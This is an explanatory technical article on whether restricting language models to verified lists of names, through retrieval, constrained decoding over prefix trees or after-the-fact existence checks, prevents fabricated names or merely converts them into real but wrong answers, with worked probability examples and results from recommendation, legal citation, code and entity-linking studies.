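# Does restricting a language model to verified names fix fabrication or hide it?

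## What a restriction to real names can and cannot change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. This procedure does not check whether the things named in the text exist. As a result, the text sometimes names a book, software package or court case that doesn't exist, and the made-up name looks like any other. Researchers call this fabrication or hallucination, though hallucination also covers other kinds of false statement.

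A common remedy for fabrication is a verified list, a finite set of names that a system accepts as real, such as a shop's catalogue, a registry of software packages or a database of case law. The system either outputs only names on the list or checks each name against it afterwards. Developers use this method to link names in a text to encyclopedia entries, recommend products, write commands that install software, supply scholarly references and cite cases. It can eliminate invented names, but that doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong answers.

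An AI-generated summer reading list for 2025 illustrates how restricting a model to real names can prevent invented titles without making its recommendations correct. The Chicago Sun-Times and at least one edition of the Philadelphia Inquirer printed the list, and only five of its fifteen titles were real, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. One entry was *Hurricane Season* by Brit Bennett, described as a story of family tensions as a Category 5 storm approaches. Bennett wrote no such book. Fernanda Melchor did write a novel called *Hurricane Season*, according to Book and Film Globe's *These Aren't the Books You're Looking For*. If the system had been restricted to titles in a bookseller's catalogue, it could still have output *Hurricane Season*, and a reader who ordered it would have received a different book by a different author.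 A stricter list that paired titles with authors would have blocked the entry, but the system might then have substituted one of Bennett's actual novels and kept the description of a hurricane story she never wrote.

That case is hypothetical, but Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) recorded a real one in computer code in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*. A model had to draw a horizontal stem plot (a chart of points on stalks). Without restrictions, it called the plotting function with a setting that the researchers class as imaginary. They then blocked library calls that did not match the library's documentation. The new code used three real settings, all for line and marker style, and still did not make the plot horizontal.

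### Where a restriction can act

A language model writes in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. A title like *Hurricane Season* therefore takes two or more draws. Each token drawn can be likely even if the author in question wrote no book with that title.

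Before the model starts writing, a developer can add a retrieval step, which fetches candidate names from the list and puts them into the prompt, the text that the model continues. This makes real names more probable, but the model can still write a name that is not on the list. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of research on recommender systems, that candidate lists in the prompt reduce invented items but do not rule them out, and that a catalogue of realistic size does not fit into a prompt. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried retrieval on the names of software packages. The rate of invented names fell in four of five models, though only slightly in some, and did not reach zero in any.

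The restriction can also act during generation, usually through constrained decoding, which requires no change to the model. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general loop. At each step, an extra program tests whether adding each token in the vocabulary to the text so far would still allow a valid output. Tokens that fail get a probability of zero, and the software draws from the rest. For a list of names, the test can be a lookup in a prefix tree, which stores the allowed names token by token and stores shared beginnings only once. After "Hurricane", only tokens that continue a catalogue title with that beginning remain available.

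Finally, a developer can let the model write freely and run an existence check on the result, that is, a test of whether the named thing is real. The check is ordinary code. What happens when a name fails it is a design decision, and one that matters a good deal for the accuracy of the system:

- The system can swap in the nearest real name. BIGRec, a recommender that Wang and colleagues describe, replaces an invented item with the real item closest to it in meaning.
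- It can send the draft back for another attempt. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, describes academic search tools that label each paper they retrieve, have the model cite by label, and use a script to confirm that every label belongs to the retrieved set.
- It can give no answer, which researchers call abstention.

Blocking and checking can both guarantee that only names on the list get through, which a prompt cannot do. But the list may be incomplete or wrong. The model can't recommend a real book that is missing from the catalogue, and a fake paper in a scholarly index passes every check against that index. Tay expects the risk from fake papers to grow as they multiply.

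### Four outcomes that sum to one

Any request for a name ends in one of four ways. The answer is correct; or it is wrong-but-real, naming something that exists but is not the right answer or does not support the claim; or it is invented; or the system withholds it. Write $c$, $w$, $f$ and $a$ for the shares of requests that end in each way. Then

$$c + w + f + a = 1.$$

If a restriction reduces $f$ to zero, the other three shares must together grow by exactly the old value of $f$. On the newspaper list, $f$ was ten out of fifteen. A perfect catalogue restriction would have left ten slots to fill with suitable real books, unsuitable real books or blanks, and the equation does not determine the mix.

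The system's design partly determines where $f$ goes. Constrained decoding over a list with no "none of these" entry cannot withhold a name, so all of $f$ moves to $c$ and $w$. Swapping in the nearest real name does the same. Deleting whatever fails the check moves all of $f$ to $a$. Withholding is sometimes the best possible result. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked a commercial legal research tool for notable opinions by a judge who never existed. No entry in any database could have been correct, but the tool returned a real case that another judge had decided.

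A study of output formats shows how large the flow into $w$ can be. It doesn't involve names, but the same accounting applies. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave short reasoning problems to three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters (very small by current standards) and required the answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. When the prompt merely requested the format, 12.0% of outputs were usable and right, 49.5% were usable but wrong, and 38.5% were unusable. When constrained decoding enforced it, practically every output was usable, with 11.0% of all outputs right and 88.9% wrong. The entire unusable share had become usable but wrong answers. Some of the unusable outputs had contained right answers, and counting those raises accuracy under the prompt alone to 19.7%.

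Other experiments had the opposite result. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of similar size on fourteen tasks. Enforcing the format again made every output valid, but the content score also rose, in one model from 0.771 to 0.986. Many of the original failures were prices written as text where the format required a number, and the model wrote the right number once it had to. The remaining errors were errors of understanding. For example, one model, told to search the web and then send an email, only ever did the search, with or without the restriction.

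Fourteen hand-made tasks are weak evidence. A stronger reason to doubt that blocking is harmful in itself is the proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, that it cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt stays the same and the right answer is among the allowed outputs. They attribute the losses in earlier studies mainly to comparisons that also changed the prompt or the required format. That may explain part of Ray's result, but it does not predict how much of $f$ will turn into $c$ in a given application. With names from code libraries, results have varied. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested a partial, documentation-based restriction with three models on three sets of programming problems. For one model on one set, the share of answers with imaginary features fell from 10.4% to 6.7%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 8.9% to 6.5%. For another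 combination of model and problem set, imaginary features fell from 22.2% to 18.1% and correct programs rose from 10% to 11.5%.

### Two senses of "fix"

In a weaker sense, a restriction fixes fabrication if the whole system, list included, is right more often than it was. To test this, run the same model on the same requests with the same prompt, once with the restriction and once without, and compare $c$. (It is worth reporting $w$ and $a$ as well, since a user may well prefer a blank to a wrong answer.)

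In a stronger sense, fabrication is fixed only if the model's underlying tendency has changed, so that it would invent less without the restriction. To test this, one can switch the restriction off, give the same requests to the model from before and after the intervention, and compare $f$.

A rate of zero invented names does not show that a tool is useful or that its model has learned anything. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a legal tool that answers every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. It would never cite a non-existent case, but it would be useless. Similarly, a model with random settings, which has learned nothing, could generate book titles through a prefix tree of real titles. Every title it completed would be real, because the tree allows no others, whatever model is used.

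Ordinary constrained decoding cannot pass the stronger test because it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its probabilities). Builders reasonably count this as a merit. Five models got exactly the same scores on a general programming test with PackMonitor, which blocks invented package names, as without it. But the models' tendency to invent names is also unchanged. Miranda-Pena and colleagues similarly point out that repairing code after generation doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the invented feature remains the most likely thing for it to write next time.

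A model's tendency to invent names still matters under a restriction, because restrictions usually cover only a small part of what the model writes. PackMonitor acts only on the names that follow an installation command. It leaves all other text unrestricted by design, so that ordinary prose and code are unaffected. The same model can still put an invented package into its explanation or a separate requirements file, where the restriction does nothing to reduce that tendency.

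### What builders and sceptics claim

The builders argue from the fact that some claims, unlike the soundness of a theory, can be settled by looking them up, such as whether a package name is in the registry. Liu, Liu and colleagues infer that invented package names, unlike most false statements by language models, are preventable in principle, and in their tests the rate fell to zero in every model. They note that the list has to be correct and complete, and that a valid name does not guarantee that the program runs. Tay similarly concludes that retrieval plus a check by code largely removes one common source of references to papers that do not exist. Preventing invented names is useful in itself, especially in software, because attackers can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code.

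Sceptics mostly accept this but object to the errors that remain. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal appeals rule for a 30-day deadline. The rule exists and concerns the right topic, but the answer applies it too broadly. An existence check would miss this error. Catching it takes a support check, in which somebody reads the source to see whether it says what the answer cites it for. Magesh and colleagues call such errors "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright", because they are harder to spot. Restricting the output to real cases also removes a warning, since a lawyer who looks up an invented citation and can't find it learns to distrust the rest of the answer.

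Part of the quarrel is over a word. LexisNexis advertised legal citations that were "100% hallucination-free", which, Magesh and colleagues observe, can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. The rest is an empirical question, and one can say fairly exactly what it turns on. Suppose a reader or a checking program misses a fraction $m_f$ of invented names and a fraction $m_w$ of wrong-but-real ones, and suppose the restriction turns a fraction $r$ of the formerly invented answers into wrong-but-real ones. Then, if nothing else changes, fewer errors slip through after the restriction than before it only when

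$$r < \frac{m_f}{m_w}.$$

If nobody checks the names, as seems to have happened with the reading list, both fractions are one and the restriction cannot make things worse. The sceptics' worry applies to users who do look names up.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) provides some figures for the two fractions. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI systems with search tools look for them. All but one of the systems found more than 80% of the non-existent cases. The weaker systems found only around half of the misquotations and misstated holdings, though GPT-5, the most thorough, caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings. Suppose a weaker checker misses 20% of the invented cases and 50% of the misrepresented ones. The threshold is then 40%. If more than that share of the formerly invented citations are replaced by real cases that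 do not support the claim, more errors get past the checker than before, even though no cases are invented.

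## How blocking tokens moves probability onto real names

Under constrained decoding, the share $r$ of formerly invented answers that become real but wrong names depends on where the model's probability moves once the invented names are blocked.

At each position, the software uses the prefix tree to find which tokens can continue a listed name and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing them by their sum so that they add up to one again. After drawing a token or taking the most likely one, it moves down the tree and repeats the process until the name is complete.

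*GRAFT* (2026) is a search system in which the model writes out the identifiers of scientific papers. The software follows the 50 most probable partial identifiers at once, a method known as beam search, and discards any that end before they are complete. The tree lookups take negligible time in *GRAFT*, but *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that a naive implementation of them is too slow on the chips that run large models.

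Blocking and renormalising fit into one formula. Write $h_t$ for the prompt plus everything written before position $t$, $\pi(z \mid h_t)$ for the model's own probability of token $z$, and $A(h_t)$ for the set of allowed tokens. The new probability of an allowed token is

$$q(z \mid h_t) = \frac{\pi(z \mid h_t)}{\alpha(h_t)}, \qquad \alpha(h_t) = \sum_{a \in A(h_t)} \pi(a \mid h_t),$$

and every other token gets zero. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call $\alpha$ the feasible mass. It is the share of probability that the model gave to allowed tokens before the software blocked the rest.

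### A worked example

Suppose a reader describes a novel and asks a model for its title. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a title that doesn't exist, 0.06 to a real but wrong title and 0.04 to the right one. If the software could block the made-up title as a whole, it would divide the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.10, raising the wrong title to 0.60 and the right one to 0.40.

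Accuracy and the rate of wrong-but-real answers have both risen tenfold. The odds between the two real titles are still three to two against the right one, because both probabilities were divided by the same number. Of the 0.90 that used to be invented, 0.54 is now wrong-but-real, so $r$ is 0.60. That is above the 40% threshold for the weaker checker described earlier, which misses 20% of invented names and 50% of wrong-but-real ones. That checker now misses 30 errors per hundred requests, up from 21.

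This assumes that the software picks its output at random. Many systems always pick the most likely output instead. With those systems, blocking replaces the made-up title with the wrong real title every time, so accuracy stays at zero.

### Why token-by-token blocking gives different odds

The 0.60 and 0.40 come from removing whole names. Constrained decoding blocks tokens one position at a time, which generally produces different probabilities.

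Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show this with strings of five binary digits. The 17 allowed strings are 00000 and the sixteen that begin with 1. The model gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of 1/32. Both 0 and 1 can begin an allowed string, so the software blocks nothing at the first position and each digit keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, it allows only 0 at the remaining four positions. The string 00000 therefore ends up with a probability of 1/2, and the other sixteen allowed strings share the remaining half. If the software had instead removed the 15 forbidden strings and renormalised, each allowed string would have a probability of 1/17.

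The general rule, which Reddy and colleagues derive from the formula above, is that a complete name's new probability is its old probability divided by the product of the feasible masses along its path:

$$q(\text{name}) = \frac{\pi(\text{name})}{\alpha(h_1)\,\alpha(h_2)\cdots\alpha(h_T)}.$$

For 00000, the feasible mass is 1 at the first position and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16. Dividing the string's original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. For strings that begin with 1, the feasible mass is always 1, so their probabilities stay at 1/32. Dividing the probabilities of different names by different numbers distorts the odds between them.

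This happens because blocking ignores what fraction of the probability after each token belongs to allowed strings. In the example, that fraction is a sixteenth after a first 0 and one after a first 1. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call this fraction the token's future validity, written $\Phi$. Getting the exact distribution requires multiplying each allowed token's probability by its $\Phi$ before renormalising. The weights for 0 and 1 then become $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 1$, giving the correct ratio of 1 to 16. Ordinary blocking treats $\Phi$ as 1 for every allowed token, so it is exact only when $\Phi$ is the same for all of them.

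With names, this makes the outcome depend on spelling. In the novel example, suppose the right title is *Silver Harbour* and the wrong real one is *Winter Orchard*, with one token per word. If the made-up title is *Silver Lantern*, the first token "Silver" has a probability of 0.94 (0.90 from the made-up title and 0.04 from the right one). The software allows "Silver" because it begins a real title, then allows only "Harbour" after it, so the right title gets 0.94. If the made-up title is *Winter Lantern*, the wrong title gets 0.96 in the same way.

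| Restriction | Made-up title | Right | Wrong-but-real | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Whole names struck out | any | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Token by token | *Copper Lantern* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Token by token | *Silver Lantern* | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Token by token | *Winter Lantern* | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 |

The last three rows differ only in the first word of a nonexistent book's title, so the distortion isn't always harmful. When an invented name begins like the right one, its probability moves there. This may be common, since models often invent names by garbling real ones, but it depends on how a given model garbles them, and the method doesn't guarantee it.

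Nie and colleagues measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On lists of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, the distance between the token-by-token distribution and the exact one ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. On sequences of balanced brackets, it reached 0.996.

Nie and colleagues closed the gap to within rounding error on finite lists of up to 2,000 strings by computing $\Phi$ exactly from the prefix tree. This requires the model's probability for every string on the list, which takes a lot of computation for a catalogue of millions, and they prove that the exact calculation is intractable for general grammars. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small add-on, called SHIM, to estimate future validity from 1,000 unrestricted outputs per grammar. SHIM brought the output four to five times closer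 to the exact distribution than plain blocking did, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested it on database queries and formulas for program verification, but not on lists of names.

A better model would still have this problem. In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal search model whose relevance estimates over all possible documents are exactly right. They then restrict it to a random subset of documents, as one would when using a general model to search a particular library. They prove that the token probabilities still have a minimum error, which is larger when relevance is concentrated on few documents. Intuitively, as with the binary strings, the model can't tell from the first token how many of the documents that begin with it are in the library. A model trained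 on that library from the start would not have this error. Wu, Yang and colleagues also prove that beam search can put the best document first and still miss many of the other relevant ones, so a user who asks for ten real papers could be worse off than a user who asks for one.

### What renormalising throws away

When little of the model's probability was on allowed tokens, blocking has to change its output a great deal. Reddy and colleagues measure the change at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it comes out as

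$$\log \frac{1}{\alpha(h_t)}.$$

With natural logarithms, a step with a feasible mass of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the divergence, one with 0.10 adds 2.3 and one with 0.001 adds 6.9. The total divergence is the sum of these amounts over an output's steps, averaged over the outputs that the restricted system produces. Accuracy, counting only valid answers, can change by at most the square root of half the total. If a name takes one step at a feasible mass of 0.99, accuracy can change by at most about 7 percentage points. At 0.10 the limit is above 100 points, so it doesn't constrain accuracy.

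One of their examples shows that blocking can seriously harm a model's answer. The model had to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and give the answer as a JSON object. Under blocking it answered 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, instead of 14. The feasible mass never rose above 0.53. It was close to zero for the first few tokens, where the format requires a brace but the model put most of its probability on ordinary words.

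None of this is visible in the output. Compare the invented novel request with a second one, where the model gives 0.60 to the wrong title, 0.40 to the right one and nothing to any made-up title. After whole-name renormalising, the two requests look identical, and a system that reports its confidence would report 60% both times. In the first case, however, nine-tenths of the probability had been on a book that doesn't exist. That is a warning sign, and the software can detect it because it has already calculated the feasible mass, $\alpha$, in order to renormalise. A developer can log $\alpha$ with almost no extra computation, or avoid losing the information by not renormalising, as in the entity linker GENRE. A system could then withhold a name whenever the feasible mass falls below some cut-off, which would move part of the invented share to $a$ rather than to $w$.

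On competition mathematics, Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between an output's logged feasible mass, summed over its steps, and whether the output was correct. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested small models on a task closer to name lists, where they had to pick one of ten tool names or answer "None". When blocking removed less than about 48% of the probability at the first token, the amount removed did not predict how much the answers suffered. Above that, it predicted the damage strongly. The analysis was exploratory and the breakpoint is uncertain (the interval runs from 32% to 52%), but it suggests that an alarm based on the probability removed should use a threshold rather than a sliding scale.

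A low feasible mass can mean that the model favours an invented name, or merely that it was about to write "The title is". The log also has to cover the whole name, not just the first token. If the made-up title is *Silver Lantern*, the feasible mass is 1 at the first word but only about 0.04 at the second.

### Does blocking make answers worse?

Nguyen and colleagues prove directly from the formula for whole names that blocking cannot lower expected accuracy. The restricted probability of the right answer is its original probability divided by a product of feasible masses. Each mass is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. Blocking also cannot lower accuracy when the software always picks the most likely token, because if the unrestricted answer was right and allowed, the mask changes none of its tokens.

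The table above is consistent with this rule, as the right title's probability never drops below 0.04. In the last row it stays at exactly 0.04, while the wrong title's probability rises from 0.06 to 0.96. The proof rules out a loss of accuracy, but every invented answer could still turn into a real but wrong one.

The proof requires that the mask allow the right answer and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It reasoned freely, and the mask applied only to the final answer. For Llama3-8B, enforcing the format alone left accuracy at 53.6%. Requiring exactly four letters as well raised it to 71.0%, the largest gain of this kind in the study. In one typical repair, the reasoning correctly listed o, y, a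 and a, but the model miscopied them as "oya" when it answered freely. The mask changed the answer to "oyaa".

The result was different when the natural answer was not on the list. In a test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues told four models to answer "Positive" or "Negative" but let them output only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though suitable words were available.

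Other researchers report substantial losses in accuracy. Ray, whose small models gave far more wrong answers in valid form under a hard constraint, also had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether the format was enforced or only requested in the prompt, but enforcing it reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In nearly all the failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which calendar software would accept.

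If the proof is right, blocking alone can't have caused this. The restricted run must have blocked some outputs that counted as correct in the free run, or the prompt or settings must have differed. A mask can easily forbid more than its designer intended, for instance by requiring a particular spacing or order of fields. The effect also varies by model. In Ray's main experiment, two Qwen models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points of accuracy, while SmolLM2 gained because its free JSON was so often malformed.

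Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, identified one way that blocking tokens can shift probability by accident. A single token can span two parts of a format, such as a space and a quotation mark. A naive mask checks the parts separately and blocks the combined token, so the model has to continue from a sequence it would hardly ever have written. On school mathematics problems with answers in JSON, the accuracy of Mistral 7B fell from 41.5% to 30.8% under a naive mask, but was 41.8% under a mask that allowed the combined tokens. A prefix tree of names carries the same risk if it stores only one tokenization of each name, such as one without the leading space that the model would normally produce.

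Researchers still disagree about how much of the remaining loss comes from the mask. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of it to the prompt. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it accounted for 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format. Reddy and colleagues found the reverse on 500 competition problems. Asking for a format lowered their six models' accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28.

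Averaging explains some of the difference. In JSON alone, the smallest model in *The Format Tax* scored about 11 points lower on the same set of problems with enforcement than with only the request. Scoring probably explains more. Reddy and colleagues gave the free runs credit for correct answers in any form, including forms that the mask forbids. With the mask on, the reasoning steps also had to fit inside the JSON object. Neither comparison meets the conditions of the proof, so the losses can be real without contradicting it. A developer who switches on a restriction also usually changes several of these things at once.

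The tool-name experiment comes closest to a verified list. It compared free answers of up to 256 tokens with answers restricted to the ten names plus "None", using three models and requests in English and Korean. The restriction improved the choice of tool in all six combinations of model and language, by 10 to 63 points. But it also made the models more likely to name a tool when none fitted. In those cases, accuracy fell in five of the six combinations, by as much as 29.5 points, although "None" was on the list and the prompt offered it.

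In a third condition, the software cut off free answers after one line. In Korean, the cut-off lowered the smallest model's score on the "None" requests by 20.0 points, and the list restored 19.5 of them. Across all the models, the list turned 698 wrong responses to such requests into right ones, and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that a restriction repairs unreadable output but does not change the model's judgment.

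### Writing a draft first

Feasible mass depends on the preceding text, which a developer can change. Reddy and colleagues use this in a method they call draft-conditioned constrained decoding. A model first answers without the mask. The software then adds this draft to the prompt, and a model writes the final answer under the mask. With the draft in the prompt, the model gives more probability to the required tokens, so blocking changes less.

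On school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% with ordinary constrained decoding to 39.0%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 86.4% to 95.2%. Average accuracy over six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The method still did better when both approaches had the same token budget, so extra text alone does not explain the gains. It took 13% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 36% longer for the smallest model. The developer can also generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest logged feasible mass.

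Two other sets of results support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer first and format afterwards. In Ray's calendar test, unconstrained answers were 91.5% accurate, and remained so after ordinary code reformatted them.

The quality of the draft also limits the accuracy of the final answer. In the four models for which Reddy and colleagues report these figures, the second pass kept 73% to 84% of correct drafts correct, but it turned a wrong draft into a right answer in only 0.2% to 3.3% of cases. These were mathematics problems, where a wrong draft contains a wrong number. If the draft recommends a book that doesn't exist, the second pass must still output a real title, and the draft will probably have made titles similar to the invented one more likely.

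## Linking names in text to encyclopedia entries

Entity linking matches a name in a text to the entry for the thing it refers to, usually in an encyclopedia or a database. The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the name "Scott Young" in a report on a soccer match. Wikipedia has articles on a Welsh footballer, an American football player and a writer with that name, and the linker has to pick the Welsh footballer. News searches can depend on this step, since a search for the basketball player Michael Jordan shouldn't return articles about the mathematician.

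Restricting a model to real names suits this task unusually well. The list contains every entry in the encyclopedia, so the restriction never excludes the right entry if one exists. Researchers also have large collections of texts in which the right entry for each name is known, so they can count how often the model picks a real but incorrect entry.

### GENRE with and without its prefix tree

De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, introduced GENRE, the first linker to write out an entry's name token by token. It reads a passage with one name marked and writes the title of a Wikipedia article. Most earlier linkers treated each entry as a separate class and compared a numerical summary of the text with a stored summary of every entry. De Cao and colleagues trained BART, an existing language model, further on nine million Wikipedia links. A prefix tree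 of the roughly six million titles, which takes up about 600 megabytes, restricts the output to those titles.

Unlike the constrained decoding described earlier, GENRE doesn't renormalise the remaining probabilities after it blocks tokens that continue no title. A title's score is therefore the product of the probabilities that the model originally gave its tokens. In the earlier example of the novel, *Silver Harbour* would keep its 0.04 and *Winter Orchard* its 0.06, whatever word the made-up title began with. So GENRE ranks titles as if it had removed each unlisted title whole, except that the beam search may drop some listed titles too early. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions and found that scoring without renormalisation worked better.

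They also tested GENRE on six sets of texts with the restrictions partly or wholly removed:

| What the model may write | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Any text | 79.6 |
| Any Wikipedia title | 85.1 |
| Any title on a supplied shortlist for that name | 88.8 |

F1 combines the share of links that are right with the share of names that got the right link. GENRE gives one answer per name, so its F1 is roughly the percentage of names it links correctly.

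The first row has neither the prefix tree nor the shortlists. The tree of all titles, which rules out invented ones, therefore accounts for 5.5 points of the gain, and the shortlists, which earlier researchers had compiled, account for the other 3.7. Every answer in the second row is already a real title, so the shortlists can only have helped by removing real but wrong titles that the model would otherwise have chosen. With both restrictions, about 11 names in a hundred still link to an existing but wrong article.

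The three scores give only a range for $r$, the share of formerly invented answers that become wrong-but-real, because they do not show how many of the unrestricted errors were invented titles. Without restrictions, the model linked 20.4 names in a hundred incorrectly. If all 20.4 were invented titles, the tree corrected 5.5 of them and turned the other 14.9 into links to real but wrong articles, which makes $r$ about 73%. If only 5.5 were invented, the tree corrected them all and $r$ is zero. Both figures assume that the tree changes no answer that was already a real title. The 40% threshold for the weaker checker in the earlier example lies inside this range, so even a clear gain in accuracy doesn't show whether more errors would now get past such a checker.

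The model's own tendency to write unlisted titles is the same in all three rows, but it depends heavily on training. GENRE was trained on this exact task with millions of Wikipedia titles, and it wrote the right one about four times in five without any restriction. *AGNUS LLM* (Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues, 2025) used general-purpose chat models with no training in linking, put the candidate entries into the prompt, and restricted the output to those candidates. With the restriction, Llama 3 reached an F1 of 84.0 on a standard set of news articles. Without it, the models scored close to zero if the output had to match a candidate exactly. Replacing the output with the most similar candidate brought Llama 3 back to 76.5, so most of the loss came from differences in wording. Constrained decoding scored 7.5 points higher than this simple repair.

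A developer can extend a list of names without retraining the model. De Cao and colleagues collected 50 articles that Wikipedia's editors had created after GENRE's training data ended, and GENRE linked 33 of 50 mentions of them correctly. It got all 19 mentions that used the exact title right, but only 14 of the other 31. They conclude that GENRE is biased towards copying the name as it appears in the text. This helps with new articles but is less helpful when several people share a name, because Wikipedia often gives the bare name to the best-known of them. For example, the article titled "Michael Jordan" is about the basketball player, while the title of the mathematician's article includes a middle initial.

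### The popular namesake

In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) built a test called ShadowLink for names shared by a well-known and a lesser-known entity. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name could refer to. For each of 904 names, they took the article with the most links from other Wikipedia articles (the Top set) and a namesake with fewer links (the Shadow set). They then found short passages about each on outside web pages and cut the full name down to the shared part, so that passages about John Smith and Paul Smith would both mention only "Smith". A control group, the Tail set, contains 904 obscure entities, most with distinctive names.

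They gave these passages to eight linkers, which could answer with any entry. The F1 scores were as follows:

| System | Top | Shadow | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| TagMe 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| GENRE | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| WAT | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| REL | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| AGDISTIS/MAG | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia Spotlight | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| FOX | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

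Every system did worst on the rarer namesakes. Two people who checked a sample found that 85% of the passages contained enough information to tell the two namesakes apart. On those passages they scored 0.96 for Shadow and 0.95 for Top, but their task was easier because they only had to choose between the two.

Rarity alone is not the problem, because GENRE scored 0.93 on obscure entities with distinctive names. The difficulty comes from rarity together with a shared name, and one can see why by writing out the odds. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan, and a linker has to decide between the scientist and the player. By Bayes' rule,

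$$\frac{P(\text{scientist}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{player}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{scientist})}{P(\text{player})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{scientist})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{player})}.$$

The first fraction on the right reflects how often the name refers to each man. If it means the player 95 times in 100, the scientist is the better guess only when the surrounding words are more than 19 times as likely in a text about him as in one about the player. A linker that gives those words too little weight will choose the player. Provatorova and colleagues found that GENRE, REL and WAT all chose the player for a sentence about the scientist, and still did after the researchers added a mention of machine learning. A verified list doesn't prevent this error, because both men are on it.

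To measure this effect, Provatorova and colleagues also put each shared name into sentences with no information about its bearer, such as "This reminded me of Smith today." They treated the linker's answer to such a sentence as its default. On the Shadow passages, GENRE gave a wrong answer 73.9% of the time, and 59% of those were its default. The default made up about two-thirds of wrong answers for REL and WAT but only a third for AIDA, which had the best Shadow score.

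For REL and WAT, the default was mostly the popular namesake, since the default was right more often than wrong on the Top passages. GENRE's default was wrong on those passages twice as often as it was right, so it must often have been a third entry. GENRE's tendency to copy may explain this, if an article had just the shared name as its title. The typical error is therefore a link to the real entry that the model associates most strongly with the name, which is often, but not always, the most famous one.

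Such an error is hard for readers to notice because the linked article has the right name at the top. The linker's confidence scores may not reveal it either. WAT gave the uninformative sentences lower scores, so a developer could filter them out, but Provatorova and colleagues could not do this with GENRE or REL.

WAT could also give no link. In the error analysis of the Shadow passages, it was right 25.1% of the time, wrong 47.4% of the time and gave no link 27.5% of the time. GENRE was right about as often, at 26.1%, but it always gave a link, so it was wrong in the other 73.9% of cases, more than one and a half times WAT's rate. However, WAT did not give fewer links where it was more likely to be wrong. It gave no link just as often on the Top passages, where it was right much more often.

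### How newer language models handle namesakes

Noullet and colleagues compared their method with GENRE on KORE 50, a set of 50 hand-written sentences full of ambiguous names and lesser-known entities. GENRE scored 54.2. Mistral, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, scored 82.3 when restricted to the candidate entries, although it had not been trained to link names. GENRE scored higher on ordinary news, 93.3 to 86.7, but it had been trained on articles from the same collection.

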